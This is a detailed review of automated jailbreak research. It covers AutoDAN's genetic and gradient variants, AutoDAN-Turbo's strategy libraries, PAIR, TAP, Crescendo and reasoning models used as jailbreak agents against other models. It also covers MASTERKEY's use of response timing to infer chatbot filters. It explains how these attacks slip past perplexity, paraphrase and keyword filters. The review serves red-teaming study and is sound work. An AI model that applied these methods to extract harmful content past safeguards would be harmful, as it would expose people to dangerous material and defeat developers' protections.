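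The program keeps the highest-scoring words in a dictionary. In every prompt, it finds words with near-synonyms in the dictionary and replaces some of them at random. This is meant to spread good words through the population, but the rule in the published pseudocode favors the worse synonyms. It sets a synonym's chance of being used to its score divided by the total for all the synonyms, and the scores are negative. With scores of −1 and −3, the better synonym would get a chance of 0.25 and the worse one 0.75. Only words that already rank near the top get into the dictionary, which limits the effect.

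Word scores are a crude measure. A word that contributes nothing still gets a high score if it appears in successful prompts, and the scores don't capture cases where two words work only in combination.

### When the search stops

AutoDAN also checks the target's replies against a list of typical refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". The search ends when the start of a reply contains none of these phrases, or after 100 iterations. AutoDAN then returns the prompt with the highest fitness.

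Liu and colleagues used the same list as their main test of success, so the search stops as soon as a reply passes the test later used to grade it, even if the reply is useless. Conversely, a full answer with a legal warning may count as a refusal, because the list includes the word "illegal". Liu and colleagues therefore added GPT-4 as a second judge, to decide whether each reply essentially answered the question.

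### Results on AdvBench

Liu and colleagues ran their tests on 520 requests from AdvBench, a benchmark that Zou and colleagues built to evaluate GCG. Its subjects include misinformation, cybercrime, discrimination and dangerous or illegal suggestions. For each request, Liu and colleagues generated a separate prompt with each automatic method. They attacked three open models with about 7 billion parameters each. Vicuna and Guanaco are community models fine-tuned from Meta's Llama. Llama-2-7b-chat is Meta's own chat model, which had much more safety training and ran without a system prompt.

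| Method | ASR, Vicuna | ASR, Guanaco | ASR, Llama-2 | Average perplexity of the Llama-2 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten DAN | 34.2% | 36.2% | 2.3% | 23 |
| GCG | 97.1% | 98.1% | 45.4% | 1,028 |
| AutoDAN, sentence rounds only | 97.3% | 98.3% | 56.2% | 40 |
| AutoDAN, full version | 97.7% | 98.5% | 60.8% | 54 |

AutoDAN and GCG were nearly tied on the two weaker models, where neither had much room to improve. On Llama-2, AutoDAN succeeded on 316 requests and GCG on 236. The handwritten prompt worked on only 12, even though AutoDAN's prompts all descend from such a prompt. When GPT-4 judged success instead of the phrase list, the full version's success rate was somewhat higher on Llama-2, at 65.6%, and lower on Vicuna, at 91.7%.

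The gap between AutoDAN and GCG on Llama-2 is probably real, but its size depends on how Liu and colleagues ran GCG. GCG's reported success against this model varies a lot between studies. Zou and colleagues got 56% with a separate suffix for each of 100 requests, and Mazeika and colleagues got 31.8% with a different set of requests and a different judge.

Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that AutoDAN performs poorly on Llama-2 with a robust system prompt. Companies normally add a system prompt to their chatbots, so the 60.8% may overstate how vulnerable a deployed chatbot was. The weaker performance is consistent with Arditi and colleagues' finding that the default system prompt helped Llama-2 keep refusing.

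### Which parts of the search matter

Liu and colleagues then added the components one at a time. The first AutoDAN version below starts from an ordinary instruction, about as long as the DAN prompt, to act as an assistant that answers everything. It varies this instruction by replacing words with synonyms. Liu and colleagues also sent the prompts made for Llama-2 to the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. The times are per request on one A100 chip.

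| Version | ASR, Llama-2 | ASR, GPT-3.5 (transfer) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 45.4% | 16.5% | 922 s |
| Genetic algorithm with an ordinary starting prompt | 27.3% | 30.2% | 838 s |
| Adding the DAN starting prompt | 41.5% | 45.4% | 767 s |
| Adding rewrites by GPT-4 | 56.2% | 61.9% | 723 s |
| Adding word rounds | 60.8% | 65.8% | 715 s |

The genetic algorithm alone did much worse than GCG on Llama-2. It overtook GCG only after Liu and colleagues gave it a human-written jailbreak and a strong language model to vary it. Each addition added about 14 percentage points, while the word rounds, the most elaborate part of the design, added fewer than five. Much of AutoDAN's strength therefore comes from the human-written DAN prompts.

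Liu and colleagues attribute the gain from GPT-4 to better mutation, but the mutation rate was 1%, so mutation probably doesn't account for most of the gain. The varied starting population may have mattered more. In a separate test on 100 requests, starting with GPT-4's rewrites gave an attack success rate of 51% on Llama-2, compared with 33% for versions of the original made with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. The researchers found the GPT-4 versions more fluent and reasonable.

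Each addition also reduced the running time by helping the search succeed, and therefore stop, sooner. Even so, at 715 seconds each, 520 prompts take a little over four days on one chip, and Liu and colleagues name the amount of computation required as a limitation.

### Transfer to other models and requests

Liu and colleagues first tested transfer among their three open models.

| Model the prompt was made for | Model tested | GCG | AutoDAN |
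|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | Guanaco | 11.9% | 70.6% |
| Vicuna | Llama-2 | 2.7% | 6.4% |
| Guanaco | Vicuna | 14.0% | 73.7% |
| Guanaco | Llama-2 | 2.3% | 6.4% |
| Llama-2 | Vicuna | 13.7% | 72.9% |
| Llama-2 | Guanaco | 11.5% | 73.1% |

AutoDAN's prompts transferred between models far better than GCG's, but very unevenly. Prompts made for Llama-2 worked on Vicuna for 72.9% of requests, while prompts made for Vicuna worked on Llama-2 for only 6.4%. Success depended almost entirely on the model being attacked. AutoDAN's prompts succeeded a little over 70% of the time on Vicuna and Guanaco, whichever model they were made for, but rarely worked on Llama-2 unless they were made for it. A search against an easy target stops early, before it has to find prompts that would work on a harder one.

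Liu and colleagues suggest that readable prompts transfer better because they exploit flaws that language models share, while gradients lead GCG to quirks of one model. The drop in transfer late in Zou and colleagues' run supports the claim about GCG. A simpler possible reason for AutoDAN's better transfer is that its prompts are variants of a jailbreak that already worked on about a third of requests with Vicuna and Guanaco. That can't be the whole reason, though, because the version with an ordinary starting prompt still beat GCG on GPT-3.5, by 30.2% to 16.5%.

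Liu and colleagues also compared AutoDAN with GCG in its weakest form for transfer, optimising each suffix for one request on one model. Zou and colleagues, who optimised for many requests on several models and tried several suffixes, had reached 86.6% on GPT-3.5, compared with AutoDAN's 65.8%. The same problem affects the test of whether a prompt made for one request works on others. When Liu and colleagues tried each prompt on the next 20 requests, AutoDAN succeeded 28.1% of the time on Llama-2 and GCG 12.9%, but Zou and colleagues' shared suffix had worked on 84% of new requests.

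The handwritten baseline looks weak too. Liu and colleagues' DAN prompt worked on 0.4% of requests with the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. Shen and colleagues' jailbreaks averaged a 51.7% success rate on questions about illegal activity with a March 2023 version of the same model. The questions and judges were different, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap, so Liu and colleagues may have picked a prompt that no longer worked well. AutoDAN clearly improved on its starting prompt, but the results don't show that it beat the best handwritten prompts of the time.

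Fewer than 1% of the prompts from the full version of AutoDAN worked on the June 2023 release of GPT-4, and GCG did no better. Liu and colleagues say they designed AutoDAN mainly for testing models with white-box access, and that improving transfer would need separate work.

### What readability gains

To test AutoDAN against a perplexity filter, Liu and colleagues set the threshold using the perplexity of the AdvBench requests and rejected any prompt above it. AutoDAN's success rates did not change on any of the three models. GCG's success rate fell from 45.4% to zero on Llama-2, the hardest of the three to attack, but only from 97.1% to 39.2% on Vicuna and from 98.1% to 40.6% on Guanaco.

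Paraphrasing showed a clearer difference between GCG and AutoDAN on Vicuna. Liu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 reword each prompt before it reached the target model, and tested this on 100 requests. GCG's success rate fell from 97% to 6%, because the paraphrase usually dropped the garbled suffix. AutoDAN's fell from 97% to 68%, because a meaningful prompt can still work after rewording.

Later work supports the basic point about perplexity. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a perplexity threshold detected unreadable attacks extremely well and readable ones poorly. *LatentBreak* (2025) argues that AutoDAN gets past such filters because averaging perplexity over a whole prompt can hide a short stretch of gibberish inside a long readable text. That can't fully explain how Liu and colleagues' version gets past them, because its search works on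 readable sentences throughout.

Gradient-based attacks may not have to produce gibberish. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024), a perplexity filter perfectly separated ordinary adversarial suffixes from natural prompts. But when the researchers optimised the suffixes with the filter in mind, their perplexity fell well below that of natural prompts. The researchers deliberately made the test easy by forbidding only the word "purple", so the result may not carry over to harmful requests.

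### The other AutoDAN

A second attack from October 2023, also called AutoDAN, has a similar goal but a different method. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN: Interpretable Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, built readable suffixes one token at a time from left to right, without a population or a handwritten starting prompt. Liu and colleagues presented their AutoDAN at the ICLR conference in 2024, and Zhu and colleagues presented theirs at COLM the same year, so "AutoDAN" in later work can mean either attack.

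Zhu and colleagues give each candidate for the next token $x$ a score with two parts. If $q$ is the harmful request, $a$ the suffix so far and $r$ the agreeing sentence, the score is

$$w\,\log P(r\mid q,a,x)+\log P(x\mid q,a)$$

The first part is higher for tokens that make the agreeing sentence more likely, and the second is higher for tokens that read naturally at that point. The weight $w$ sets the balance between them. Computing the first part exactly for the whole vocabulary would be too slow, so the program uses gradients to shortlist tokens, as GCG does, and calculates exact scores only for those.

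Which part of the sum has more influence depends on the preceding text. After the word "by", many continuations are about equally natural, so the first part can decide between them. After "by inject", almost nothing but "ing" is readable, so the second part overrides the first. GCG changes tokens in the middle of a fixed-length string, where one replacement can make everything after it unreadable. Zhu and colleagues consider this an important reason why GCG rarely finds readable text.

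Their filter used a more realistic threshold than Liu and colleagues' did. They collected over 20,000 prompts from real users and set the threshold so that the filter would wrongly flag 10% of them. On Vicuna, one suffix trained on 25 requests worked on 88% of 25 new ones, with or without the filter. The filter cut GCG's success rate from 96.4% to zero. A version of GCG with a penalty for high perplexity still succeeded 21.1% of the time, a much less encouraging result for gradient attacks than the one on the word "purple". The readable suffixes had an average perplexity of 12, while the median user prompt had 126, so any threshold strict enough to stop them would have blocked most ordinary users' prompts.

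Zhu and colleagues measured the perplexity of 12 on the suffix alone, using Vicuna-13B, while Liu and colleagues used GPT-2 to measure their prompts, which averaged 54 when targeting Llama-2. Perplexities from different language models aren't comparable, as *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out, so the lower figure doesn't show that the suffixes are more natural.

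Suffixes made on Vicuna alone got harmful answers past all the safeguards on Microsoft's hosted GPT-3.5 for 58.9% of requests and on its hosted GPT-4 for 28.9%. The rates for GCG were 12.8% and zero, though again with a single source model.

Zhu and colleagues searched only for readable text that would make the model likely to agree, yet many of the suffixes they found used tricks familiar from handwritten jailbreaks. Some moved the request into a fictional setting, a foreign language or computer code. Others gave the model detailed instructions about the form of its answer. Zhu and colleagues link the first group to mismatched generalisation and the second to competing objectives, the two weaknesses Wei and colleagues had described. These suffixes are better evidence for Wei and colleagues' account than the success of DAN-style prompts, because no person supplied the tricks.

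## AutoDAN-Turbo and other attackers that accumulate strategies

The original AutoDAN starts from scratch with every request. Later attackers search over general strategies, such as role play, and leave the wording of each prompt to an attacker model. One strategy can work for many requests and targets, so a program that records successful ones can improve with use.

People wrote the first lists of strategies. The attack PAP rewrites requests using 40 persuasion techniques, and Rainbow Teaming works from eight predefined strategies. In *AutoDAN-Turbo*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) argued that such lists depend on their designers' imagination and that these attacks typically use one strategy at a time. Their program compiles its own list. Xiaogeng Liu, the lead author, was also lead author of the original AutoDAN paper.

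### PAIR and TAP

AutoDAN-Turbo builds on two earlier black-box attacks in which one model refines prompts for another. In PAIR (Chao and colleagues, 2023), the attacker model writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge model rates the reply. The attacker model receives all of this as input for its next attempt. Reddy, Saban and Zagula (2025) note in *AutoAdv* that PAIR often succeeds with fewer than 20 queries. TAP, by Mehrotra and colleagues, turns PAIR's single line of revisions into a tree. It writes several revisions at each step, drops the weak ones and continues from the best. Neither attack keeps information from one request to use on the next.

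### How AutoDAN-Turbo fills its library

Besides the attacker and target models, AutoDAN-Turbo uses a scorer model, which rates how harmful each reply is, and a summariser model, which describes what made one prompt score higher than another.

Liu and colleagues define a strategy as any text that raises the score when added to a prompt. Suppose prompt $P_i$ got the reply $R_i$ with score $S_i$, and prompt $P_j$ got a higher score $S_j$. The summariser names and describes the difference between the two prompts. The program stores this description and the gain, $S_j-S_i$, under the embedding of $R_i$, a list of numbers that represents the reply's meaning. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. Since $R_i$ is often a refusal, the library records which strategy overcame which kind of refusal.

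In a hypothetical run, the attacker model writes its first prompt without a strategy, because there is no reply to look up yet. The target refuses, and the scorer gives the refusal a 2. The program embeds the refusal, finds the four library entries with the most similar embeddings, and keeps the two with the largest past gains, which are 6 and 4 points. A strategy with a gain above 5 can be used alone, so the attacker model writes its second prompt with only the 6-point strategy. The reply scores 7. The summariser compares the two prompts, and if it finds a strategy that the library lacks, the program adds it with a gain of 5, filed under the refusal. The next turn starts from the second reply. The loop ends when a reply scores above 8.5, or after 150 turns.

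If no retrieved strategy has a gain above 5, the attacker model gets those with gains between 2 and 5 and may combine them. If every gain is below 2, the program tells it to avoid those strategies and find a new one.

Each entry in the library is a guess about why one prompt scored higher than another. The two prompts usually differ in several ways, and the summariser can't test which difference raised the score, so it may record a strategy that had no effect. The original AutoDAN can similarly favour words that just happen to appear in good prompts. Looking up strategies by refusal may also work less well on models that refuse in stock phrases, because those refusals look alike whatever triggered them.

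### Tests on HarmBench

Liu and colleagues first filled an empty library using 50 requests. They then ran through HarmBench's 400 requests five times, adding strategies to the library, and froze it for a final, scored pass. With up to 150 turns per request, the five learning passes could use up to 300,000 prompts. The researchers gave the competing methods the same total number of iterations.

The judge for the final pass was HarmBench's classifier, a version of Llama-2 13B trained to detect replies that are both harmful and relevant to the request. The table gives attack success rates for five of the eight targets, with Llama-3 70B as AutoDAN-Turbo's attacker and summariser.

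| Target | PAIR | TAP | Rainbow Teaming | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 13.8% | 8.3% | 19.8% | 34.3% |
| Llama-2 70B | 6.9% | 8.4% | 20.3% | 47.2% |
| Llama-3 70B | 21.5% | 24.4% | 24.4% | 67.2% |
| Gemini Pro | 43.0% | 57.4% | 59.3% | 64.0% |
| GPT-4-1106-turbo | 31.6% | 35.8% | 51.7% | 88.5% |
| Average of all eight targets | 22.8% | 26.0% | 33.1% | 57.7% |

The paper's headline claim of a 74.3% higher success rate is relative. AutoDAN-Turbo averaged 57.7%, compared with 33.1% for Rainbow Teaming, a difference of 24.6 percentage points.

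The success rate on GPT-4-1106-turbo, a model from November 2023, rose from 88.5% to 93.4%, or about 20 more of the 400 requests, when Liu and colleagues added seven strategies from other researchers' papers. They added the strategies after 3,000 iterations in which the program had found nothing new. Adding them at the start gave only 90.2%, perhaps because the library had nothing yet to combine them with. The results with Gemma 7B, a much smaller attacker model, are less certain because the paper gives its success rate on GPT-4-1106-turbo as 83.8% in one table and 73.8% in another.

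Many of the successful replies may not have been very useful. Liu and colleagues also graded replies with StrongREJECT, which scores quality from 0 to 1, and AutoDAN-Turbo averaged 0.25. Even if every failed attempt scored zero, the successful ones would have averaged only about 0.43.

Once its strategy library was built, AutoDAN-Turbo with Gemma 7B as the attacker averaged 6.7 queries per successful jailbreak, compared with 52.6 for PAIR and 51.7 for TAP. These averages exclude failed attempts, which favours PAIR and TAP because they failed more often. But they also exclude the queries used to build the library, which matter a great deal to someone with only a few requests, unless that person downloads a finished library.

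Liu and colleagues tested the program on the same 400 requests it had learned from, which could have inflated the results. When they tested it on requests from other datasets, success rates fell by less than 4%, so the strategies apparently weren't specific to HarmBench.

The comparison with TAP is harder to trust. HarmBench's results, which Liu and colleagues reproduce, include a transfer version of TAP that succeeded on 58.5% of requests with the same GPT-4 model, well above the 35.8% for TAP in Liu and colleagues' main comparison. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) also cites a direct comparison by Havaei and colleagues in which TAP was more effective than AutoDAN-Turbo. A library clearly reduces the number of queries per jailbreak, but whether it makes more jailbreaks possible is less certain.

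### More computation for each attack

AutoDAN-Turbo writes one prompt per turn. *AutoDAN-Reasoning* (Liu and Xiao, 2025) keeps the same strategy library but uses more computation on each turn, in two ways.

In Best-of-N, the attacker model writes N prompts using the same retrieved strategies. The program sends them all to the target, and the prompt with the highest-scoring reply becomes the starting point for the next turn. Beam search looks for good combinations of strategies. It retrieves a larger pool, tries W strategies from it one at a time, and then pairs each with every unused strategy in the pool. It keeps the best W combinations and can extend those again.

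Liu and Xiao used the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as both attacker and scorer. They again tested on HarmBench's 400 requests, with the HarmBench classifier as the judge.

| Target | AutoDAN-Turbo | Best-of-N, N = 8 | Beam search, W = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 67.8% | 79.4% | 81.3% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 68.9% | 82.0% | 84.5% |
| o4-mini | 21.2% | 26.1% | 33.7% |

On Llama-3.1 70B, beam search succeeded on about 62 more requests than the original program. Four prompts per turn gave most of the benefit of Best-of-N, reaching 81.2% on that model. On OpenAI's o4-mini, beam search was still improving at the largest setting, rising from 28.0% with W = 4 to 33.7% with W = 8.

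Liu and Xiao conclude that combining strategies matters most against well-protected models. But beam search also sends far more prompts. The pool must be larger than W, so with W = 8 it contains at least nine strategies. Trying eight of them singly and then pairing each with the other eight takes 8 + 8 × 8 = 72 prompts in a single turn, while Best-of-N with N = 8 takes eight. Part of the gap between 26.1% and 33.7% could come from the additional attempts. The main results don't include AutoDAN-Turbo with an equal number of queries, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from better search. Liu and Xiao name computational demands and delay as the main limitation.

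### From strategies to programs

AutoDAN-Turbo stores a strategy only when a score improves. Researchers have since changed what the attacker stores. In *AutoRISE* (2026), an agent edits a Python program that generates the jailbreak prompts, so it can change how the attack proceeds as well as which strategies it uses. *JailbreakSkill* (2026) uses a memory of failed attacks to refine or combine the procedures in its library.

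*RedEvoAgent* (2026) condenses records of past attacks into a short, human-readable guide for an attacking agent on how to use existing tools, including GCG. Red teams need to check how the attacker's approach is changing, which is difficult to do from raw logs.

### Attacks that unfold over a conversation

PAIR's target sees each prompt without the earlier ones, so the attacker can't build on the target's earlier replies. Crescendo, by Russinovich and colleagues, begins with harmless questions and escalates gradually, using the target's replies. Tempest explores several continuations of a conversation and follows those where the target partly complies. *AJAR* (2026) points out that testing with attacks like these requires tracking branching conversations and failed lines of questioning as well as prompts and scores.

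More turns don't necessarily make an attack stronger. Panfilov and colleagues found that, given the same number of queries, Crescendo was less effective overall than PAIR and TAP, though it did better on the more robust targets. They attribute Crescendo's original success to its attacker model, GPT-4, which was very capable for its time.

AutoAdv attacks through multi-turn conversations and reuses approaches that worked before. When it succeeds, it records which of 28 predefined types of approach it used, on which target and at which turn, and it later suggests the highest-ranked types to the attacker model. Reddy and colleagues tested it on 100 requests, with Grok 3 Mini as the attacker and up to six turns per request. It succeeded on 95% of them against Llama-3.1 8B, 86% against GPT-4o-mini and 99% against Qwen3 235B.

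When Reddy and colleagues switched off the memory, the success rate on Llama-3.1 8B fell from 95% to 89%. Removing the human-written example jailbreaks from the attacker model's instructions reduced it more, to 78%. The original AutoDAN also depended on a human-written prompt. Reddy and colleagues used a lenient criterion for success, though. A reply passed if it wasn't a refusal and its ratings for how convincing and how specific it was, each from 1 to 5, added up to at least 3.

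### Reasoning models as attackers

Reasoning models plan each reply in text that the target doesn't see. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) tested whether this ability makes much of the machinery in earlier attacks unnecessary. They gave four reasoning models written instructions and had each pursue 70 harmful goals, one at a time, in ten-turn conversations with each of nine targets. This produced 25,200 replies. Three judge models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, rated each reply from 0 to 5, reserving 5 for detailed instructions that a layperson could follow. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 were also targets, so each rated some of its own replies, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was an attacker as well.

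| Attacker | Goals with a top score on at least one target | Average score per reply |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.0% | 1.85 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87.1% | 2.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.4% | 1.70 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.9% | 0.55 |

The study's best-known figure is an overall success rate of 97.14%, which means that at least one reply got the top score for 68 of the 70 goals. Each goal had 360 replies, ten from each of 36 pairings of attacker and target. The share of replies that got the top score was much lower, ranging by category from 2.31% for drugs to 7.89% for cybercrime.

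Results varied as much by target as by attacker. Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring reply for only 2.9% of the goals, Llama 3.1 70B for 32.9%, o4-mini for 34.3%, GPT-4o for 61.4% and DeepSeek-V3 for 90%. The conversations clearly made a difference, because even DeepSeek-V3 gave top-scoring replies to only 4.3% of the same requests when the researchers made them directly.

Hagendorff and colleagues argue that reasoning is essential to the attack. As a control, they used DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, as the attacker on a random subset of the goals, and only four of 900 replies got the top score. But its average score was 0.89, higher than the 0.55 of Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model. Qwen3 often revealed its plan to the target, and sometimes it confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. Reasoning may help some models attack, but it evidently isn't enough.

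The attackers were also less autonomous than the title suggests. When given only a brief order to jailbreak the target, they didn't appear able to succeed. With the full instructions, they mostly used the persuasive approaches the researchers had suggested and showed little creativity. The method is still easy to use because the same instructions were used for every goal and target, but people had written and extensively tested those instructions.

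Hagendorff and colleagues warn that these results point to an "alignment regression", in which each generation of more capable models can erode the safety of earlier ones. Their study makes this plausible but doesn't test it, because it used four attackers from four companies rather than a series of increasingly capable models. The attackers' willingness to carry out jailbreaks also affected the results. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes recognised that it had achieved a jailbreak and withdrew, citing ethical concerns, while Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail.

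### Attacker skill and target weakness

A high success rate can come from a skilled attacker or a weak target, and testing one attacker on one target doesn't show which. Testing many attackers on many targets does. Liu and colleagues did this with AutoDAN-Turbo, using a fixed library of 21 strategies learned with Llama-2 7B. The table shows part of their results, with a row for each target and a column for each attacker.

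| Target | Llama-2 7B attacking | Llama-3 70B attacking | Gemini Pro attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 27.5% | 33.4% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3 70B | 41.3% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| Gemini Pro | 48.0% | 64.4% | 63.2% |

In the full grid of seven models, average success rates range from about 37% to 50% across attackers and from about 32% to 59% across targets, so the choice of target made roughly twice as much difference as the choice of attacker. AutoDAN-Turbo rarely succeeded against some targets. With Gemma 7B as its attacker, it succeeded on 3.0% of requests with Claude 2 and 1.6% with Claude 2.1, while asking directly worked on 2.0% for each model.

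Panfilov and colleagues ran a much larger test, with more than 600 attacker-target pairs. They first fine-tuned the attacker models to remove their safety training, so that refusals by an attacker wouldn't look like a lack of skill. They then ran PAIR, TAP, PAP and Crescendo on 50 HarmBench requests and kept the best result for each pair. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Success fell sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker.

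They describe this with a capability gap, $\delta$. If $a$ is the attacker's score as a fraction and $t$ the target's, then

$$\delta=\mathrm{logit}(a)-\mathrm{logit}(t),\qquad \mathrm{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and the typical relationship across their targets is

$$\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{ASR})=1.73\,\delta-0.79$$

For an attacker that scores 0.62, the formula gives an attack success rate of 68% on a target that scores 0.40, 31% on one that scores 0.62, and 9% on one that scores 0.80. It partly supports the alignment regression claim, because it implies that better models are better attackers. But it also implies that better models are harder to attack, so a new model would mainly endanger older models that are still in use.

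Four early Llama models were much more robust than the formula predicts from their scores. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that unusually heavy safety training explains this. Later Llama models follow the general trend. Capability therefore only roughly predicts how well a target resists attack, and a developer can protect a less capable model by training it heavily to refuse.

Capability may be a poor measure of attackers too. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) describes attackers with only about a billion parameters that were trained for the task with reinforcement learning and succeeded against far larger models. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that such training could break their formula, but note that trained attackers often transfer poorly to newer targets.

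Panfilov and colleagues forecast that attackers of fixed ability, including people, will become less effective as models improve. Attackers that accumulate strategies don't have a fixed ability. In *RedDarwin*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) turned 47 published attacks into programs and had an agent revise and combine them. Revision raised the attacks' average success rate from 18.8% to 47.3% on the same requests and the same four development models. With ten queries per request, agents using the resulting collection succeeded on 100% of the 50 test requests with GPT-5.6 Sol, 92% with Claude Sonnet 5 and 80% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The researchers reported these figures themselves and used a single model as judge.

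## How MASTERKEY infers filters and trains a prompt generator

An attacker model uses the target's replies to improve its prompts, which is hard when every failed prompt gets the same short apology. Deng and colleagues had this problem in 2023 with Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat, and developed MASTERKEY to solve it. They used a chatbot's response times to infer what was blocking the prompts, and trained a language model to write prompts likely to get through.

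### Eighty-five prompts and four chatbots

Deng and colleagues started with the usage policies of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Baidu, the Chinese company behind the chatbot Ernie. They sorted the forbidden uses into ten categories and wrote five questions for each to test what the chatbots refused. All four companies forbade illegal activity, harmful or abusive content, privacy violations and adult content, and their chatbots enforced those rules. The 20 questions in these four categories became the test set for the rest of the study.

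Next, they collected 85 jailbreak prompts from a website and an earlier study. If a prompt mentioned ChatGPT, they substituted the name of the chatbot they were testing. They combined every prompt with each of the 20 questions and tried each combination ten times on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bard and Bing Chat, for a total of 68,000 queries. They checked the replies by hand. The prompts succeeded 21.1% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 7.1% on GPT-4, but only 0.4% on Bard and 0.6% on Bing Chat.

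The published counts don't quite fit this design. Deng and colleagues report 400 successes with adult content on GPT-3.5 as 23.53%, which implies 1,700 attempts rather than the 4,250 in the design. The other categories have the same discrepancy, so the percentages imply 27,200 queries in total. If there were 68,000 queries and the counts are right, every rate should be two-fifths of the published one. The chatbots would still differ widely, with 1,436 successes on GPT-3.5 compared with 27 on Bard and 43 on Bing Chat.

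That contrast may exist partly because people had developed many of these prompts by trial and error on ChatGPT, and changing the name in a prompt doesn't adapt it to a different model. Google might also have trained its model to refuse more reliably. These explanations work less well for Bing Chat, which ran on a version of GPT-4 but was jailbroken far less often than OpenAI's own GPT-4 chatbot. Deng and colleagues suspected that Bing Chat and Google's chatbot both had undisclosed filters around the model.

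The chatbots' refusals were little help in inferring how their filters worked. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 named the policy at issue and explained it further if asked. Bard and Bing Chat returned only a statement that they couldn't help, and follow-up questions produced no more detail.

### Borrowing a trick from database attacks

Attackers of websites have long faced a similar lack of feedback. Many sites store data in a database and query it in a language called SQL. A badly written site puts whatever visitors type straight into the query, which lets them add commands of their own. If the site shows neither the results nor any error messages, an attacker can still add a command such as "if the version number begins with 5, wait five seconds". If the reply arrives five seconds late, the condition is true. Security researchers call this time-based blind SQL injection. With enough yes-or-no questions,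 an attacker can use it to extract a whole database, one character at a time.

Chatbots have no wait command, but they write one token at a time, so longer replies take longer. If $n$ is the number of tokens the model writes before it stops, the response time is roughly

$$T\approx a+bn$$

where $a$ is a fixed delay for the network and any preparation, and $b$ is the time per token. An apology that arrives quickly suggests that the model had written very little. One that arrives as late as a full answer suggests that the model had kept writing for some time before anything stopped it.

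Deng and colleagues first tested whether chatbots take longer to give longer answers. They asked each chatbot for answers of 50, 100, 150 and 200 tokens and got approximately those lengths. The average response time rose from 7.8 to 24.3 seconds on GPT-4, and from 10.1 to 18.5 seconds on Bing Chat. They describe the correlation between length and time as strong on all four services, but it ranged from 0.84 on GPT-4 to 0.47 on Bing Chat. Squaring these figures shows that length accounts for about 70% of the variation in time on GPT-4 but only 22% on Bing Chat. A single response time from Bing Chat is therefore a poor guide to the reply's length, and the method needs averages over many replies.

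### Timing the cut-off

For a baseline, the researchers put two harmless questions in one prompt and specified the length of each answer. They then replaced one of the two with a forbidden question, and varied which came first. The order matters because a check in each possible place would affect the timing differently:

| Where the check happens | Harmless question first | Forbidden question first |
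|---|---|---|
| On the prompt, before the model writes anything | Fast apology | Fast apology |
| On the finished reply | Full time | Full time |
| On the reply while the model writes it | Close to full time | Fast apology |

A final test checked for keyword matching. The researchers asked the chatbot for a 200-token reply with a forbidden word at a chosen position. A filter that scans for such words should stop the reply at that word. The researchers expected a filter that judges meaning to take longer, because it would have to read the context.

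These are the average times in seconds. In the last column, the number of tokens is the position of the forbidden word.

| Chatbot and tokens | Two harmless questions | Harmless question first | Forbidden question first | Forbidden word at this position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, 50 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| Bard, 100 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| Bard, 150 | 7.8 | 8.3 | 1.4 | 8.2 |
| Bard, 200 | 10.5 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 11.9 |
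| Bing Chat, 50 | 10.1 | 13.2 | 4.4 | 12.6 |
| Bing Chat, 100 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 4.7 | 15.2 |
| Bing Chat, 150 | 17.0 | 16.8 | 4.5 | 18.5 |
| Bing Chat, 200 | 20.2 | 21.6 | 4.9 | 22.1 |

When the harmless question came first, replies took about as long as the baseline, so Deng and colleagues concluded that neither service filtered prompts. When the forbidden question came first, Bard's response time at 200 tokens fell from 10.5 seconds to 1.3, which suggested that the check ran while the model was writing. The times in the last column rise with the position of the forbidden word, as would be expected if the filter matched keywords.

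Deng and colleagues also considered whether a service might check the prompt and the reply at the same time. They asked a yes-or-no question about a forbidden subject, so that the prompt contained suspicious words but the answer didn't. The chatbots answered, which the researchers took as further evidence against a filter on prompts.

### How strong the inference is

The researchers compared each set of times with the baseline using a z-test, which divides the difference between two averages by the uncertainty in that difference. If $\bar T$ is an average time, $s$ its standard deviation and $n$ the number of measurements, then

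$$z=\frac{\bar T_0-\bar T_1}{\sqrt{s_0^2/n_0+s_1^2/n_1}}$$

If there were no real difference, chance would produce a score beyond about ±2 less than 5% of the time. That probability is the p-value. When the forbidden question came first in the prompt, the scores ranged from 18.9 to 42.8, so those replies were clearly faster.

The paper's averages obscure variation in the other two comparisons. For the prompts with the harmless question first, Deng and colleagues report an average z-score of −1.46 and an average p-value of 0.34, and infer that the times did not differ significantly. But they tested eight conditions separately, and the p-value was below 0.01 in two of them and 0.04 in a third. On Bing Chat at 50 tokens, for example, the replies took 3.1 seconds longer than the baseline. For the keyword test, the average p-value is 0.07, although six of the eight values are below 0.01.

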